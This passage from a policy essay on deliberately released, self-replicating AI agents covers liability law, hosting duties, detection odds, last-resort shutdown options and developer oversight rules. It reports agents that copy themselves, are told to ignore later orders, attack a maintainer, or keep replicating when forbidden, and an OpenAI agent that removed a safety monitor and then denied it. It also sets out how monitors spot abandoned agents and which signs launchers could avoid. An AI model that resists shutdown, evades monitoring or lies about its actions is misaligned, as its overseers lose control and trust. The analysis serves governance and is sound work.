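AB 316 doesn't make anyone liable automatically. Defendants may still dispute causation and foreseeability or argue that someone else was at fault. The law also applies only when a plaintiff sues over harm, so someone on trial for hacking could still argue that the agent broke in on its own.

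Scott Shambaugh, the software maintainer whom an agent attacked in a blog post, would find it hard to win a lawsuit even with AB 316. He would first have to find out who launched the agent. He would then have to show that the post contained false statements of fact, because calling a person insecure is probably an opinion, and American law protects opinions. Translation customers would struggle to sue for negligence, which generally doesn't cover purely financial losses. They would need a contract claim against the seller, which might itself be an AI agent with a wallet.

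### When the developer blames the user

Victims are likely to sue the developer too, because it has more money and is easier to find. They would have to show that the developer failed to take reasonable care. American judges sometimes compare the burden of a precaution with the harm it would prevent. Leaving out the precaution is negligent if

$$B < \Delta P \times L$$

where $B$ is the cost of the precaution, $\Delta P$ is how far it would reduce the probability of harm, and $L$ is the size of the loss. Suppose a company that hosts a model could write once a year to the owner of every long-running agent, at a cost of $200,000. If this cut the yearly chance of a release that did $5 million of harm from 10% to 4%, it would prevent $300,000 of expected harm, so the company should do it. These figures are invented. A real court would have little data for $\Delta P$, which makes such claims hard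 to win.

A deliberate wrong by someone else can break the chain of causation, so the developer would argue that the launcher caused the harm by choosing to release the agent. That argument usually fails when the risk of such a wrong is the reason the developer should have taken care. A landlord who leaves a building's locks broken, for example, can't escape liability just by blaming the burglar. Similarly, a company that should have checked for abandoned agents can't claim that an abandoned agent was unforeseeable.

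Blycha and colleagues make a similar argument about companies that deploy agents. They say the legal test is whether the kind of harm was foreseeable, even if its exact course was not, and that published cases of agents exceeding their instructions have put deployers on notice. Palisade's experiments gave developers similar notice about self-replication.

This argument is strongest in the hosted case, especially if somebody complained about the agent and the company let it continue. It is weaker in the open-weights case, where the developer saw nothing after publication and the launcher removed the safeguards. Victims would have to argue that the developer should have tested the model for replication before publishing the weights, or should not have published them at all. Judges may hesitate to decide that question for a whole industry.

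Sharing the blame with another wrongdoer might not save a developer much money. In a California injury case, a defendant who is 10% at fault may have to pay all of the victim's economic losses if the other wrongdoer can't pay. New York's RAISE Act expressly preserves a large developer's right to argue that someone else was responsible.

Two lawsuits from 2026 raise the same question about users who deliberately hurt people. In one, Florida's attorney general sued OpenAI under consumer-protection and common law. The complaint refers to two shootings, and according to Action News Jax, the alleged gunmen reportedly asked ChatGPT questions while planning them. OpenAI responded that ChatGPT is a general-purpose tool and had repeatedly urged both people to seek support.

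In *Jane Doe v. OpenAI Foundation* (2026), a woman whose former boyfriend stalked her sued OpenAI. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker’s Delusion Through ChatGPT* (2026) reports her claim that the chatbot encouraged his delusions and helped him write false psychological reports, which he sent to her family and clients. If courts hold OpenAI liable for what these users chose to do, a developer whose model runs a released agent will find it harder to blame the launcher. But a launcher who asks the model only for translations gives the developer much less warning than a user planning a shooting does.

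Product liability might help victims because it depends more on whether the product was defective than on how its maker behaved. American courts have not settled whether software counts as a product, though a federal judge in Florida let product liability claims proceed against the chatbot company Character.AI in 2025. A victim would also have to identify a defect, such as the lack of any check on whether an agent still has an owner. The company could answer that customers pay for agents that can run for a long time without supervision.

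### California's case against OpenAI

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, brought a related case against a developer on 16 November 2026, when he sued OpenAI over the July attack on Hugging Face. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports the claim that about 700 agents took part. *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) reports the state's allegation that OpenAI admitted to investigators losing control of agents more than 80 times in testing. OpenAI had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents, according to Xinhua's account of the complaint.

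Bonta's suit against OpenAI relies on California's Unfair Competition Law and on public nuisance, which concerns interference with rights the public shares. State attorneys general had already warned OpenAI that it might have broken consumer-protection laws (*MultiState Letter to OpenAI re Hugging Face*, 2026). OpenAI's spokesman told the Associated Press that the suit singles the company out for a problem every major AI lab has identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

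The fines may be small for a company of OpenAI's size. The law allows $2,500 per violation for each of the two defendants, so the fines would total $400,000 if a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation. The total could be much larger if the court counted, for example, every customer OpenAI misled. The state also wants a judge to order OpenAI to surrender profits from the alleged violations and change its practices.

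Such an order could directly prevent future harm, unlike damages paid to a victim. If Bonta wins on nuisance, a state could use the same theory against a company whose management planned to launch an agent that nobody could stop. The theory would be less useful against someone who had already launched the agent and destroyed the passwords, because a judge can't usefully order him to stop an agent he no longer controls.

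### The EU's new product liability rules

The EU's new Product Liability Directive treats software, including AI, as a product, and applies to products that reach the market or enter service after 9 December 2026. The manufacturer must pay for harm caused by a defect even if it took every reasonable precaution. Blycha and colleagues note that defectiveness depends partly on how people can be expected to use the product and on its ability to keep learning after it is sold.

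The directive gives manufacturers less room than American negligence law does to escape liability by blaming others. If a defect and a third party's act together cause the damage, the manufacturer's liability to the victim is not reduced. But the victim must first show that the product was defective, and a model company would argue that a model is not defective just because it obeys a customer who wants it to run with nobody in charge.

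The directive excludes free and open-source software that people develop or supply outside commercial activity. A volunteer who posts an "uncensored" model without charge is probably covered by the exclusion. A company that publishes weights to attract customers to its paid services has a weaker claim, and courts will have to decide how much commercial purpose rules it out. Meta's licence has commercial terms, so its model may not count as open-source. A firm that builds an agent product on a free model and sells it is also liable for defects in the model.

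Anyone who substantially modifies a product and puts it into service also counts as its manufacturer. The man who retrains a model to remove its refusals might therefore be a manufacturer under this directive, even though he uses far too little computing to become the model's provider under the AI Act. He would not be liable under the directive if his launch was not a commercial activity, but the weekly sales of translations would be evidence that it was.

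The directive covers death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to private property or data. Someone who loses their savings to a scam agent can't recover the money under it, and neither can a business, so those victims must use national law. The Commission proposed separate rules in 2022 to make claims over AI easier to prove, but abandoned them in 2025.

### Does liability deter the people who matter?

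Liability discourages a launch only if the launcher expects to pay. His expected payment is roughly

$$q \times \min(H, W)$$

where $H$ is the harm, $W$ is the wealth a court can reach, and $q$ is the chance that victims find him, sue and win. If an agent does $1 million of harm and its launcher has $20,000 and a 10% chance of losing in court, he can expect to pay $2,000. Doubling the damages makes no difference, because he can't pay more than he has. Economists call this the judgment-proof problem.

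$q$ is small when the launcher is anonymous, and $W$ is small when he is poor. Both may be small when he is abroad, since the victim has to find him and then persuade a foreign court to enforce the judgment. Liability may even backfire by giving launchers who fear a lawsuit a reason to give up control completely, since every password and wallet they keep is evidence that links them to the agent.

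The threat of prison deters people who have no money to pay damages, but police still have to find whoever released the AI, in a country where releasing it is a crime. The ILOVEYOU worm spread from the Philippines to millions of computers in May 2000. Investigators soon identified a suspect, but prosecutors dropped the charges because no Philippine law covered what he had allegedly done. The country passed such a law within weeks, but too late to use against him.

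Liability works much better against companies, because victims can find them and they usually have assets. Victims of a released agent may get compensation mainly from companies that didn't launch it. This could encourage those companies to look for abandoned agents, but could also lead them to refuse customers whose agents are harmless.

### Insurance or a specific offence?

Compulsory insurance is one proposed answer to the judgment-proof problem. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the law professor Gabriel Weil argued for strict liability, insurance requirements, and punitive damages in smaller cases that point to a risk of uninsurable catastrophe. An insurer would have a financial reason to ask a developer whether customers could abandon agents that run on its model.

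Insurance is less suitable for the launcher. California law doesn't let insurers pay for losses that a policyholder causes wilfully, and similar rules are common elsewhere. A policy might cover a firm that loses its passwords by accident, but perhaps not one that deliberately destroys them. Someone who runs downloaded weights on rented servers can also choose not to buy insurance.

Blycha and colleagues argue, by contrast, that strict liability would make agents impractical for honest companies unless there were better ways to manage and insure the risk. They propose a registry that ties every agent to an identified legal person, and want organisations to deal only with registered agents. This could make it hard for an agent with no owner to operate, but much less so if many customers were still willing to buy cheap translations from it.

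A specific offence would apply to the launch itself. Leading AI scientists, including Yoshua Bengio, came close to this idea in a 2024 statement from Beijing, which proposed that no AI should be able to copy or improve itself "without explicit human approval and assistance". That wording is weak against deliberate release, because the launcher has explicitly approved the copying. A better offence would be knowingly starting an agent with instructions to sustain or copy itself, without keeping a working way to stop it. Britain has a comparable offence of releasing a non-native animal species into the wild, which applies whether or not the species does any damage.

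The main objection is that many harmless programs run unattended, including blockchain contracts that nobody can alter. Lawmakers could mostly meet this objection by limiting the offence to AI agents that can copy themselves or have orders to resist shutdown. They would also need to exempt people who only publish code or weights, partly because American courts have treated some code as protected speech. Proof would also be difficult because a launcher could claim that he lost the password, although an order to the AI to ignore all future instructions would be strong evidence against him.

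The offence would mainly deter people like the hobbyist, who may not realise he is doing anything wrong and doesn't particularly want to become a criminal. It wouldn't stop a determined launcher whom nobody can identify. It would also let police investigate a launch before the agent hurt anyone, which they can't easily do while the launch is legal.

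## Who can stop a released agent once it is running?

After the person who released an agent destroys the passwords needed to control it, only other people can stop it. The agent still needs a model, computers, money, accounts and a network connection, and companies control most of these. Those companies' legal duties mainly concern other dangers, such as money laundering, illegal content and Chinese access to advanced chips.

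How much a company can do depends on whether the agent calls a hosted model or carries its own weights.

| What the agent needs | Who can cut it off | Agent on a hosted model | Agent carrying its own weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| A model | Model company | Stops until it finds another model | No effect |
| Computers | Cloud and chip-rental firms | That copy stops, but a new one can run on almost any server | That copy stops, and a new one needs a suitable chip |
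| Weights to download | Model libraries | No effect unless it switches to an open model | Slows copies that can't get the weights from an existing copy |
| Money | Exchanges, card companies, some cryptocurrency issuers | Stops when its prepaid credit runs out | Stops when its prepaid server time runs out |
| Customers | Freelance sites, email providers | Loses income | Loses income |
| A network | Internet providers | Stops, because it can't reach the model | Loses contact with the world, but the model keeps running |

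### The companies an agent depends on

If a model company closes an agent's account and the agent moves to a competitor, the competitor sees only an ordinary customer unless the first company warns it. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* recommends that organisations share such warnings.

Firms that rent out servers have little power over an agent that uses a hosted model, because it can run on the cheapest machine for rent. They have more power over an agent that runs on its own copy of the model's weights, because fewer firms rent out suitable chips and the weights are slow to move. Barnett puts the weights of the top open models at about a terabyte, although much smaller models can also copy themselves.

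In the EU, the Digital Services Act requires hosting companies to let anyone report illegal content. A host that knows about illegal activity on its machines and doesn't act promptly can lose its protection from liability. But the Act rules out any general obligation to monitor customers, and a released agent may be doing something legal, such as selling honest translations. A complaint might still succeed if the agent hid from its buyers that it was an AI, because the AI Act requires disclosure. American hosts mostly handle abuse reports under their own terms of service.

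Laws against money laundering in the United States and the EU require cryptocurrency exchanges to identify their customers. However, an agent can receive cryptocurrency without an exchange, because anyone can create a wallet by generating a key. It needs an exchange mainly to convert its earnings into ordinary money, and it can avoid converting them by renting servers from hosts that accept cryptocurrency. The issuers of some stablecoins (tokens that track a currency such as the dollar) can freeze the tokens in a particular wallet, but Bitcoin has no issuer who could do this.

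Card payments give outsiders more control than cryptocurrency does. *Risks and Controls* describes Mastercard's Agent Pay, which launched in Australia in January 2026 and lets cardholders authorise an AI agent to buy things for them. The shop and the banks can tell that an agent made the purchase. If the hobbyist gave his agent a card and then destroyed every password, he could still phone the bank and cancel the card, so someone who wanted to release an agent fully would choose cryptocurrency.

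Companies that register internet domains must also act on good evidence that someone is using a domain for malware, phishing or similar abuse. Their contracts with ICANN, the organisation that coordinates domain names, have required this since 2024. This duty could hamper the criminal's scam agent, but the translation agent isn't engaged in any of these kinds of abuse, and it may not have a domain if it finds its customers through a freelance site.

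### Checking who rents the computers

If cloud companies verified their customers' identities, people who release agents would be easier to trace, and an agent would have more difficulty opening accounts for its copies. In January 2024 the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security proposed requiring American cloud companies to verify the identity of their foreign customers (*Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency*, 2024). The proposal also covered foreign resellers and required reports on large AI training runs, according to Arnold & Porter's *Department of Commerce Proposes Rule on IaaS Product-Related Customer Identification* (2024). AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, which reproduces a text collected in March 2025, still listed it as a proposal.

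These checks would do little to prevent a launch. An American who rented an American server would not have to prove his identity under the proposal, and a foreigner could pass the check and then destroy the passwords. The checks would matter more when the agent tried to spread, because each new account would need a real person's documents. The agent could pay someone to open accounts or use a stolen identity, but that would take time and money and leave more evidence.

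The Internet Infrastructure Coalition (2024), an industry group, objected that the proposal's definition of covered services lacked "a coherent and rational scope" and that companies had too little guidance on what an adequate identification programme would involve. The cost would also fall unevenly. If a check cost $2, it would be trivial for a firm whose customer pays at least $730 a month to rent an A100 chip, but it would take a large part of the first month's revenue on a $5 server, which is all a harness needs. Identification is therefore most affordable for firms that rent chips to agents carrying their own weights.

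For national security reasons, two American rules from 2026 already require some checks on who uses advanced chips. A January rule in the Federal Register (2026) allows exporters to apply to sell certain chips to China if, among other conditions, the buyer screens remote users and limits the computing power it rents out for training or running models.

The other rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), took effect on 19 November. It requires a licence to supply advanced chips to data centres that provide large amounts of computing power to companies based in China, Macau and other listed countries. Data centres must investigate who owns their customers.

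That rule applies to computing on a completely different scale from a single agent. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the threshold is a "total processing performance" of 12 million. This measure multiplies a chip's speed by the length of the numbers it works with, and an A100 scores 4,992. The threshold is therefore equivalent to

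$$\frac{12{,}000{,}000}{4{,}992} \approx 2{,}400$$

The agent that copied itself across four countries in the Palisade experiment needed one A100 per copy. The rule concerns companies from particular countries, so it would not cover a European hobbyist, however many chips he rented.

### Agent identifiers and registries

Identifying the agent itself would let the websites and customers it deals with find out who is responsible for it. *Risks and Controls* describes a design in which each agent has a digital identifier and a trusted issuer signs a credential stating, for example, which company runs the agent. A website or another agent can check the signature before doing business with the agent. Blycha and colleagues' proposed registry would go further by tying every agent to an identified legal person.

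The technical standards for such credentials are mature, according to *Risks and Controls*, but no widely trusted organisation issues them to agents. The closest precedent is Let's Encrypt, which gives websites free certificates for secure connections and became nearly universal. Companies that sell agents can issue identifiers to their own products, but someone who installs an open-source agent has no such issuer, and companies have no incentive to vouch for agents they don't control.

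Self-installed agents, including many that people might release on purpose, would therefore be the last to join a voluntary registry. An agent's account may also reveal little about its owner. On Moltbook, a social network for agents, security researchers could identify only about 17,000 people behind more than 1.5 million agents.

Even if registration were compulsory, an agent that sells translations through a freelance site could pretend to be human. The site could check every seller's identity, but that would burden thousands of human translators in order to exclude a few agents.

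Current systems use credentials that expire quickly, because cancelling one is hard when no central authority can notify everyone who might rely on it. *Risks and Controls* describes short expiry as a poor fit for long-running agents, but it could help against deliberate release. If a person had to renew the credential, an abandoned agent would lose its registration within weeks without anyone having to find it. Renewal would have to include a step the agent couldn't perform, such as an in-person identity check. Otherwise, the launcher could leave the agent the renewal keys.

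### Copies that outlive their owner's control

No one has the authority to shut down every copy of an agent once copies are running on the open internet, so an organisation that wants to limit its own agents has to do so before they start copying themselves. *Risks and Controls* places such replication "at the edge of what deployment-side governance can address". The deploying organisation can cap the agent's spending, computing power and number of copies, or choose a model too weak to replicate. But AI developers are better placed to determine which models are too weak.

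That assessment is pessimistic even though it concerns organisations that want to stay in control. The study leaves out failures where a person breaks the agreed rules. The caps would do even less in a deliberate release, because whoever launches the agent sets them.

*Risks and Controls* also describes a "shadow population" of copies that keep running after an organisation believes it has shut them down. Nobody oversees these copies, but the paper still attributes their actions to the organisation that first deployed the agent. This principle makes sense for the small company that destroyed its credentials, for the same reason that the hobbyist should remain answerable as a deployer after destroying his passwords.

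Applying the principle requires evidence, however. According to the study, an agent's logs establish responsibility only if someone can reliably connect each entry to the agent that produced it. A copy that trades under the small company's name is easy to connect to the company, but one with a new name and a new wallet may not be, especially if it runs on an open model and harness that thousands of other people use. Even if investigators identify the company and a court orders it to pay for the search, hosts would still have to remove the copy.

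### Would a duty on hosts fill the gap?

Requiring hosts to act would fill an important part of the gap that developers and deployers leave, because a host can stop an agent without finding the person who launched it. The duty could begin when a host receives good evidence that nobody has control of an agent on its machines. The host would contact the customer, wait a few days for an answer, and then suspend the server while preserving its data. A customer who proved they still had control could get the server back.

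Emailing the customer would not be enough, because the agent may control the email account and could write a convincing answer. The host would need to speak to a person and check them against the identity it recorded when the account was opened. The duty would therefore work much better if hosts, or at least those that rent out powerful chips, also identified their customers.

Complaints would also have to reach the company hosting the agent. Scott Shambaugh could see the GitHub account of the agent that attacked him but had no obvious way to know whose server it ran on. Sites where agents hold accounts would need to pass credible complaints to the host, if their records identified it.

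A broader duty requiring hosts to search for released agents would raise a serious privacy objection. Hospitals, law firms and journalists keep confidential material on rented servers, and a host that inspected every program's activity could expose it. The host could instead check only outward signs, such as traffic and payments, but it would then struggle, as a model company would, to tell abandoned agents from legitimate ones.

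Even a good detection system would mostly flag ordinary customers. Suppose a host has one million customers, 100 of whom have released an agent, and its system catches 90% of those while wrongly flagging 1% of the others. It would flag 90 customers who had released agents and about 10,000 who had not, so fewer than one flag in 100 would be right. The host could not justify suspending everyone flagged, and investigating them all would be expensive. It could avoid most of this cost by waiting for a complaint or a warning from another company, but it would then miss agents that bother nobody.

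Requiring customers to identify themselves reduces their privacy. A dissident may need to rent a server without giving a name, and a database of identity documents is a target for thieves. The requirement is easier to justify for machines with powerful AI chips than for every small website.

Hosts beyond the law's reach are a harder problem. Suppose each copy of an agent makes a new copy every ten days, and law-abiding hosts remove copies after an average of five days. A copy there leaves half a successor on average, so the line would die out. If a copy lasts 100 days on a host that ignores the law, it leaves ten successors. When a share $f$ of new copies ends up on such hosts, the average number of successors is

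$$0.5(1-f)+10f$$

This exceeds one when $f$ is above about 5%. The figures are invented, but they show how a few uncooperative hosts could sustain an agent even if the rest of the industry removed it promptly. An agent that learned which hosts ignored complaints could also put all its copies on them. Internet providers could respond by blocking traffic from those hosts, but this would also harm the hosts' innocent customers.

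A duty on hosts also doesn't cover an agent running on its owner's hardware. Barnett proposes restricting small buyers' direct purchases of AI chips and encouraging them to use cloud services instead, so that most chips stay in large data centres that governments can track. This would bring more people who run open models under hosts' supervision. But some capable models already run on ordinary desktop computers, whose sales governments could hardly restrict. A developer that launches an agent in its own data centre is also the host, so outsiders could cut off only the developer's money, customers, network or electricity.

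### Last-resort measures

If an agent became catastrophically dangerous and spread around the world, suspending accounts one by one would be too slow. In the RAND study *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, Vermeer (2025) examined three measures that the United States might take quickly and alone against an AI that imminently threatened human well-being on a large scale and the survival of the US government. The study's definition of loss of control excludes deliberate release, but the measures would work the same way against a released agent.

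A nuclear power could try to stop a released agent by detonating nuclear weapons high above the ground, creating electromagnetic pulses that damage electronics. Each explosion would produce a strong pulse over only about 100,000 square kilometres, so covering a tenth of the Earth's land would take roughly 150 explosions. The effect on computers is very uncertain because buildings shield them. A windowless building with metal siding weakens the pulse about tenfold, and Barnett notes that some data centres have special shielding. The pulses could also wreck power grids that people need to survive, and other nuclear powers might mistake the explosions for an attack and retaliate. Vermeer concludes that this approach may not be viable.

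Shutting down the internet might stop the AI from spreading and coordinating its copies. The United States might disrupt the domain name system, which translates website names into the numerical addresses that computers use. Nine of the 12 organisations that run the system's central root servers are headquartered in the US, and the others are in Sweden, the Netherlands and Japan. Most lookups would probably fail after a day. But a capable AI could save the numerical addresses beforehand and do without the names.

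The government could instead try to make the large networks that carry international traffic withdraw the routes they announce to one another, but most of those networks are probably based outside the United States. Physically cutting connections would be harder, because there are more than 1,000 internet exchange points, where networks connect to each other, and more than 600 active or planned undersea cables. Disabling the 10 to 20 largest exchanges and key groups of cables could disrupt most traffic, but some would still get through by other routes. None of these methods would delete the AI, and people would have to organise its removal without the internet, as administrators had to when the Morris worm clogged the network in 1988.

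The remaining option is to release other software against the AI. Vermeer describes "digital vermin", programs that would copy themselves onto computers and use up the resources the AI needs, and "hunter/killer" AI that would find and delete it. The hunter/killer AI could have the use of whole data centres, while the rogue AI would have to find whatever machines it could. But the hunter/killer AI might need so much independence to succeed that people could lose control of it too. Vermeer considers such tools more likely to work than the other options, though highly speculative.

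None of these measures would be proportionate against an agent that sells translations. Local measures, such as cutting power to a data centre, would suit most released agents better, but Vermeer deliberately left them out. Vermeer concludes that existing tools may not work against a globally distributed AI, which makes prevention especially important, and that governments should plan and coordinate before a crisis.

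Planning would also have to include ways to find out who was responsible. In RAND's *Infinite Potential* exercise, participants played senior US national security officials responding to a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. Attributing the attack emerged as a key need for shaping the international response. A government that mistook a hobbyist's agent for a foreign attack could retaliate against the wrong country.

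According to *Risks and Controls*, companies are not yet as prepared to coordinate a shutdown of agents as stock exchanges are to halt trading or computer emergency teams are to coordinate responses to ordinary cyberattacks. No standards body has brought together the operators who would have to stop agents across many platforms at once. It is also unclear what legal protection an operator would have if it joined a shutdown and cut off innocent customers.

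## Is this a misuse problem or an autonomy problem?

AI companies usually plan separately for people who want to cause harm and for models that might cause it on their own. Version 2 of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, for example, lists safeguards against malicious users separately from safeguards against a misaligned model. Deliberate release fits neither list well, because the person who releases the agent may mean no harm and the agent may be doing what that person asked.

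### OpenAI's two adversaries

OpenAI wrote the malicious-user list with people such as professional hackers and terrorists in mind. To show that it has dealt with them, OpenAI can make one or more of three arguments, in all of which the user is the adversary and the model is a tool. It can argue that the model refuses dangerous requests and resists attempts to trick it, that the company can catch users the model does help before the harm reaches an unacceptable scale, or that the company gives access only to people it trusts not to cause the harm.

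On the misaligned-model list, the adversary is the model. Here OpenAI can argue that:

- the model can't carry out tasks on its own,
- it applies human values in new situations,
- it follows instructions, and those instructions rule out routes to severe harm,
- people and other AI systems watch its actions and stop harmful ones,
- it lacks the permissions, outside connections or persistence that it would need.

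Several of these arguments assume that the humans around the model want to control it, and so write sensible instructions, approve its actions and limit its permissions. The customer in the hosted case instead gives the agent wide permissions, wants to approve nothing and tells it to ignore later orders. Her release is also more likely to last if the model follows instructions well, since an agent that lost track of its orders would probably soon stop paying for its server.

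The malicious-user list doesn't cover her either, because she isn't asking for anything harmful. OpenAI mentions that a model might cause harm autonomously because of "subversion by an adversary", and that safeguards against malicious users can also help against a misaligned model. But "subversion" suggests an outsider turning an agent against the person running it, and in the hosted case that person is the customer.

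OpenAI's 2023 framework left a wider gap. Its only sentence on alignment, quoted by AI Lab Watch, called for dependable evidence that a model would not start tasks at the "critical" risk level "unless explicitly instructed to do so". AI Lab Watch thought this standard, taken literally, would be roughly sufficient for safety, but it would not be sufficient against deliberate release, because whoever launches the model gives the explicit instruction.

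### What the launcher intends

Someone who deliberately releases an autonomous AI may not intend what it does later. A hobbyist might release an agent to sell honest translations, only for it to flood a freelance site with offers after a few slow weeks. He never wanted that and can no longer prevent it. Neither "misuse" nor "model failure" fully describes this case, because he chose to leave nobody in charge of the agent but didn't choose the flood.

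An agent can drift far from an ordinary commercial instruction. *Regulating AI Agents* describes a 2025 experiment in which Anthropic put Claude in charge of a small office vending machine and told it to make a profit. Claude repeatedly sold novelty metal cubes below cost, gave steep discounts to employees who asked, and proposed to deliver products in person wearing a blue blazer. A later version, with better models and a second AI agent as "CEO", did much better in Anthropic's offices, but at the *Wall Street Journal*'s headquarters it lost over $1,000, gave away a PlayStation 5 and ordered live fish.

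Nobody had malicious aims here, and Claude wasn't trying to escape. The losses were trivial because staff were watching and could end the experiment. If someone had launched the same agent and destroyed the passwords, it would have kept running until its money ran out. That might not have taken long, although models have improved a lot since then.

The vending agent was also easy to manipulate, so people with worse intentions than the owner's could start using an abandoned agent. Someone could use the hobbyist's agent for fraud months after he launched it for fun.

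### Refusals and account checks

A refusal works when a model recognises a dangerous request and declines it. OpenAI also lists more technical measures, such as removing dangerous knowledge from a model or altering its internal activity while it runs. None of these helps much if the model's task is to run a business translating brochures, which requires no dangerous knowledge. The model would have to refuse the instruction to run where nobody can stop it.

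A developer could train a model to do that, but the model would need to distinguish customers who give up control from the many legitimate customers who only want a long job done without interruptions. There is little evidence on how well this would work. In Palisade's experiment, one Qwen model's refusal rate ranged from zero to 78% depending on the target. Those prompts openly asked for a break-in, and a model has less reason to refuse a lawful request.

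OpenAI proposes to judge how well refusals work partly by how often people got past them in earlier products. AI Lab Watch objects that this record reveals little about a skilled team that keeps trying, in cases where even one success is unacceptable. How much the objection matters for deliberate release depends on the agent. The world can tolerate one released agent that runs a translation business, but perhaps not one that keeps improving and that nobody can remove.

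A model company's account checks have much the same limits as a cloud company's identity checks. They wouldn't stop the customer in the hosted case, but the company would know whom to contact afterward, and it would be harder for a banned agent to return.

OpenAI's framework covers that second use, with measures to keep banned users from opening new accounts at scale. It suggests judging these measures by how many accounts testers can create undetected. Weak checks would do little to stop an agent. In the 2026 accident at Anthropic that IST describes, Claude Mythos 5 needed only a free email address to register with a public software library.

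A company could also check accounts before the launch and let only verified customers run agents for weeks at a time. OpenAI's list includes "bespoke usage policies" that restrict stronger capabilities to trusted users. Long unsupervised operation could be one of those capabilities, and a customer would then have to show that she can stop her agent before getting access.

### Why filters miss a chain of harmless steps

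Usage monitoring checks what customers ask and what the model answers for signs of harm. Many filters assess one exchange at a time, which works well for a question about nerve gas but badly for an agent whose individual steps are all ordinary. To copy itself, for example, an agent might rent a server, transfer some files, install a program and start it, as thousands of system administrators do every day.

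Bayes' rule shows why looking at more requests doesn't solve this. Let $R$ mean that an agent has been abandoned and $S$ that someone still supervises it. If the requests $x_1, \dots, x_n$ are independent once we know which of these is true, the odds after $n$ requests are

$$\frac{P(R \mid x_1,\dots,x_n)}{P(S \mid x_1,\dots,x_n)} = \frac{P(R)}{P(S)} \prod_{i=1}^{n} \frac{P(x_i \mid R)}{P(x_i \mid S)}$$

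An abandoned agent and a supervised one are equally likely to request a brochure translation, so the likelihood ratio for that request is 1, and even a million such requests don't change the odds that the agent is abandoned.

Making the filter more sensitive doesn't help. If it wrongly flags one harmless request in 1,000, an agent that makes 1,000 harmless requests has a 63% chance of being flagged at least once, whether it is innocent or abandoned.

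An agent's whole history can be much more informative than a single sign. Suppose, using invented figures, that one agent in 10,000 is abandoned, and that 90% of abandoned agents but only 5% of supervised ones go a month without a human message. A silent month then multiplies the odds of abandonment by 18, but the probability is still only about one in 560. Suppose also that half of abandoned agents, but only one supervised agent in 1,000, have a standing instruction to ignore future orders. If the two signs are independent, finding both raises the probability to about 47%. That probability is high enough to justify a phone call to the customer, though not an immediate ban. Launchers who know what a company looks for can avoid some of the signs.

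OpenAI already has a system that examines whole sequences, which it described in August 2026, but it built the system for its own research. Detectors read a model's internal activity at every token and pass possible problems to automated investigators, which examine the agent's actions, its available reasoning and the full course of events. OpenAI aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of spotting a concern. If a critical security boundary has likely been breached, the system pages staff, who are expected to pause the activity unless they can confirm within another 30 minutes that it was a false alarm.

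The investigators look for unauthorised access, data theft, destructive behaviour and attempts to defeat safeguards. An honest translation agent does none of these, and its owner has authorised everything it does. Such a system could find the hosted agent only if OpenAI added abandonment to the list. OpenAI would also have to justify reading customers' activity this closely and pay for the extra computing.

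### When a user asks the model to escape oversight

A developer can also train a model to decline to operate outside human oversight. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), a public document describing the behaviour the company wants from its models, centres on a chain of command that governs how a model prioritises and reconciles instructions. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains why models should follow that chain and not pursue goals of their own. That principle does little against deliberate release, because a model that a user has ordered to survive is pursuing the user's goal.

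OpenAI added a section on human oversight to its Model Spec in October 2026. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) reports that, under this section, a model should stay correctable, make errors and risks visible, and not evade monitoring, correction or shutdown. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, adds that a model should actively support attempts to oversee it and flag evidence that oversight is compromised. He also notes a new rule against getting around a restriction through delegation or indirect action, so an agent shouldn't set up a second agent to do what the first may not do.

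Under these rules, a GPT agent should refuse an order to resist shutdown. It is harder to say what the agent should do if its owner simply leaves, because then there is no correction to evade. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* describes the aim as models that use good judgment while "remaining faithful to human intent and oversight". Intent and oversight usually go together, but an owner who deliberately releases an agent intends to end the oversight.

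The chain of command should settle such conflicts. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that OpenAI sets the boundaries, application developers give directions within them, and users direct the model's work subject to both. A user therefore couldn't cancel a boundary on oversight. But Mowshowitz points out that users can explicitly override some of the Spec's principles, including the one on controlling and communicating side effects, which OpenAI made overridable in October. Someone launching an agent could presumably tell it to stop reporting its side effects, which would make its actions harder for others to notice.

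Another part of the Spec favours the launcher. In Mowshowitz's reading, a model should warn people who are about to do something foolish but then let them do it. A GPT agent might tell the hobbyist that he won't be able to stop it, then start work anyway. This respects his choice, but the agent also affects other people. The Spec does tell models to check with people who might not endorse their request on reflection. For someone acting out of curiosity, a plain question before launch ("Do you want to keep a way to stop this?") might be enough.

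Anthropic's constitution, which describes the character and values the company wants Claude to have, relies less on rules of this kind. Mowshowitz contrasts its emphasis on character and virtue with OpenAI's rules of action. In the version Anthropic published in January 2026, however, not undermining appropriate human oversight of AI generally takes priority over Claude's other values, and Claude should not try to escape monitoring or copy itself out of its developer's control. If the parties directing Claude disagree about safety, Anthropic's official processes have the final say by default.

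A customer therefore can't authorise Claude to escape from Anthropic. It is less clear whether she can tell it to keep working after she has thrown away her own passwords, since Anthropic could still cut it off and some human oversight would remain. Both companies could settle this with one explicit rule that a model should not start or continue open-ended autonomous work if it has good reason to believe that no responsible person can stop it.

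Such a rule would still depend on training. *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) reports OpenAI's admission that its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Spec. A week before releasing the new version, OpenAI disclosed that one of its agents had removed a safety monitor and then denied it. Zhang and colleagues' earlier experiment is another reason for caution, because some models kept replicating after the researchers forbade them to use the resources this required.

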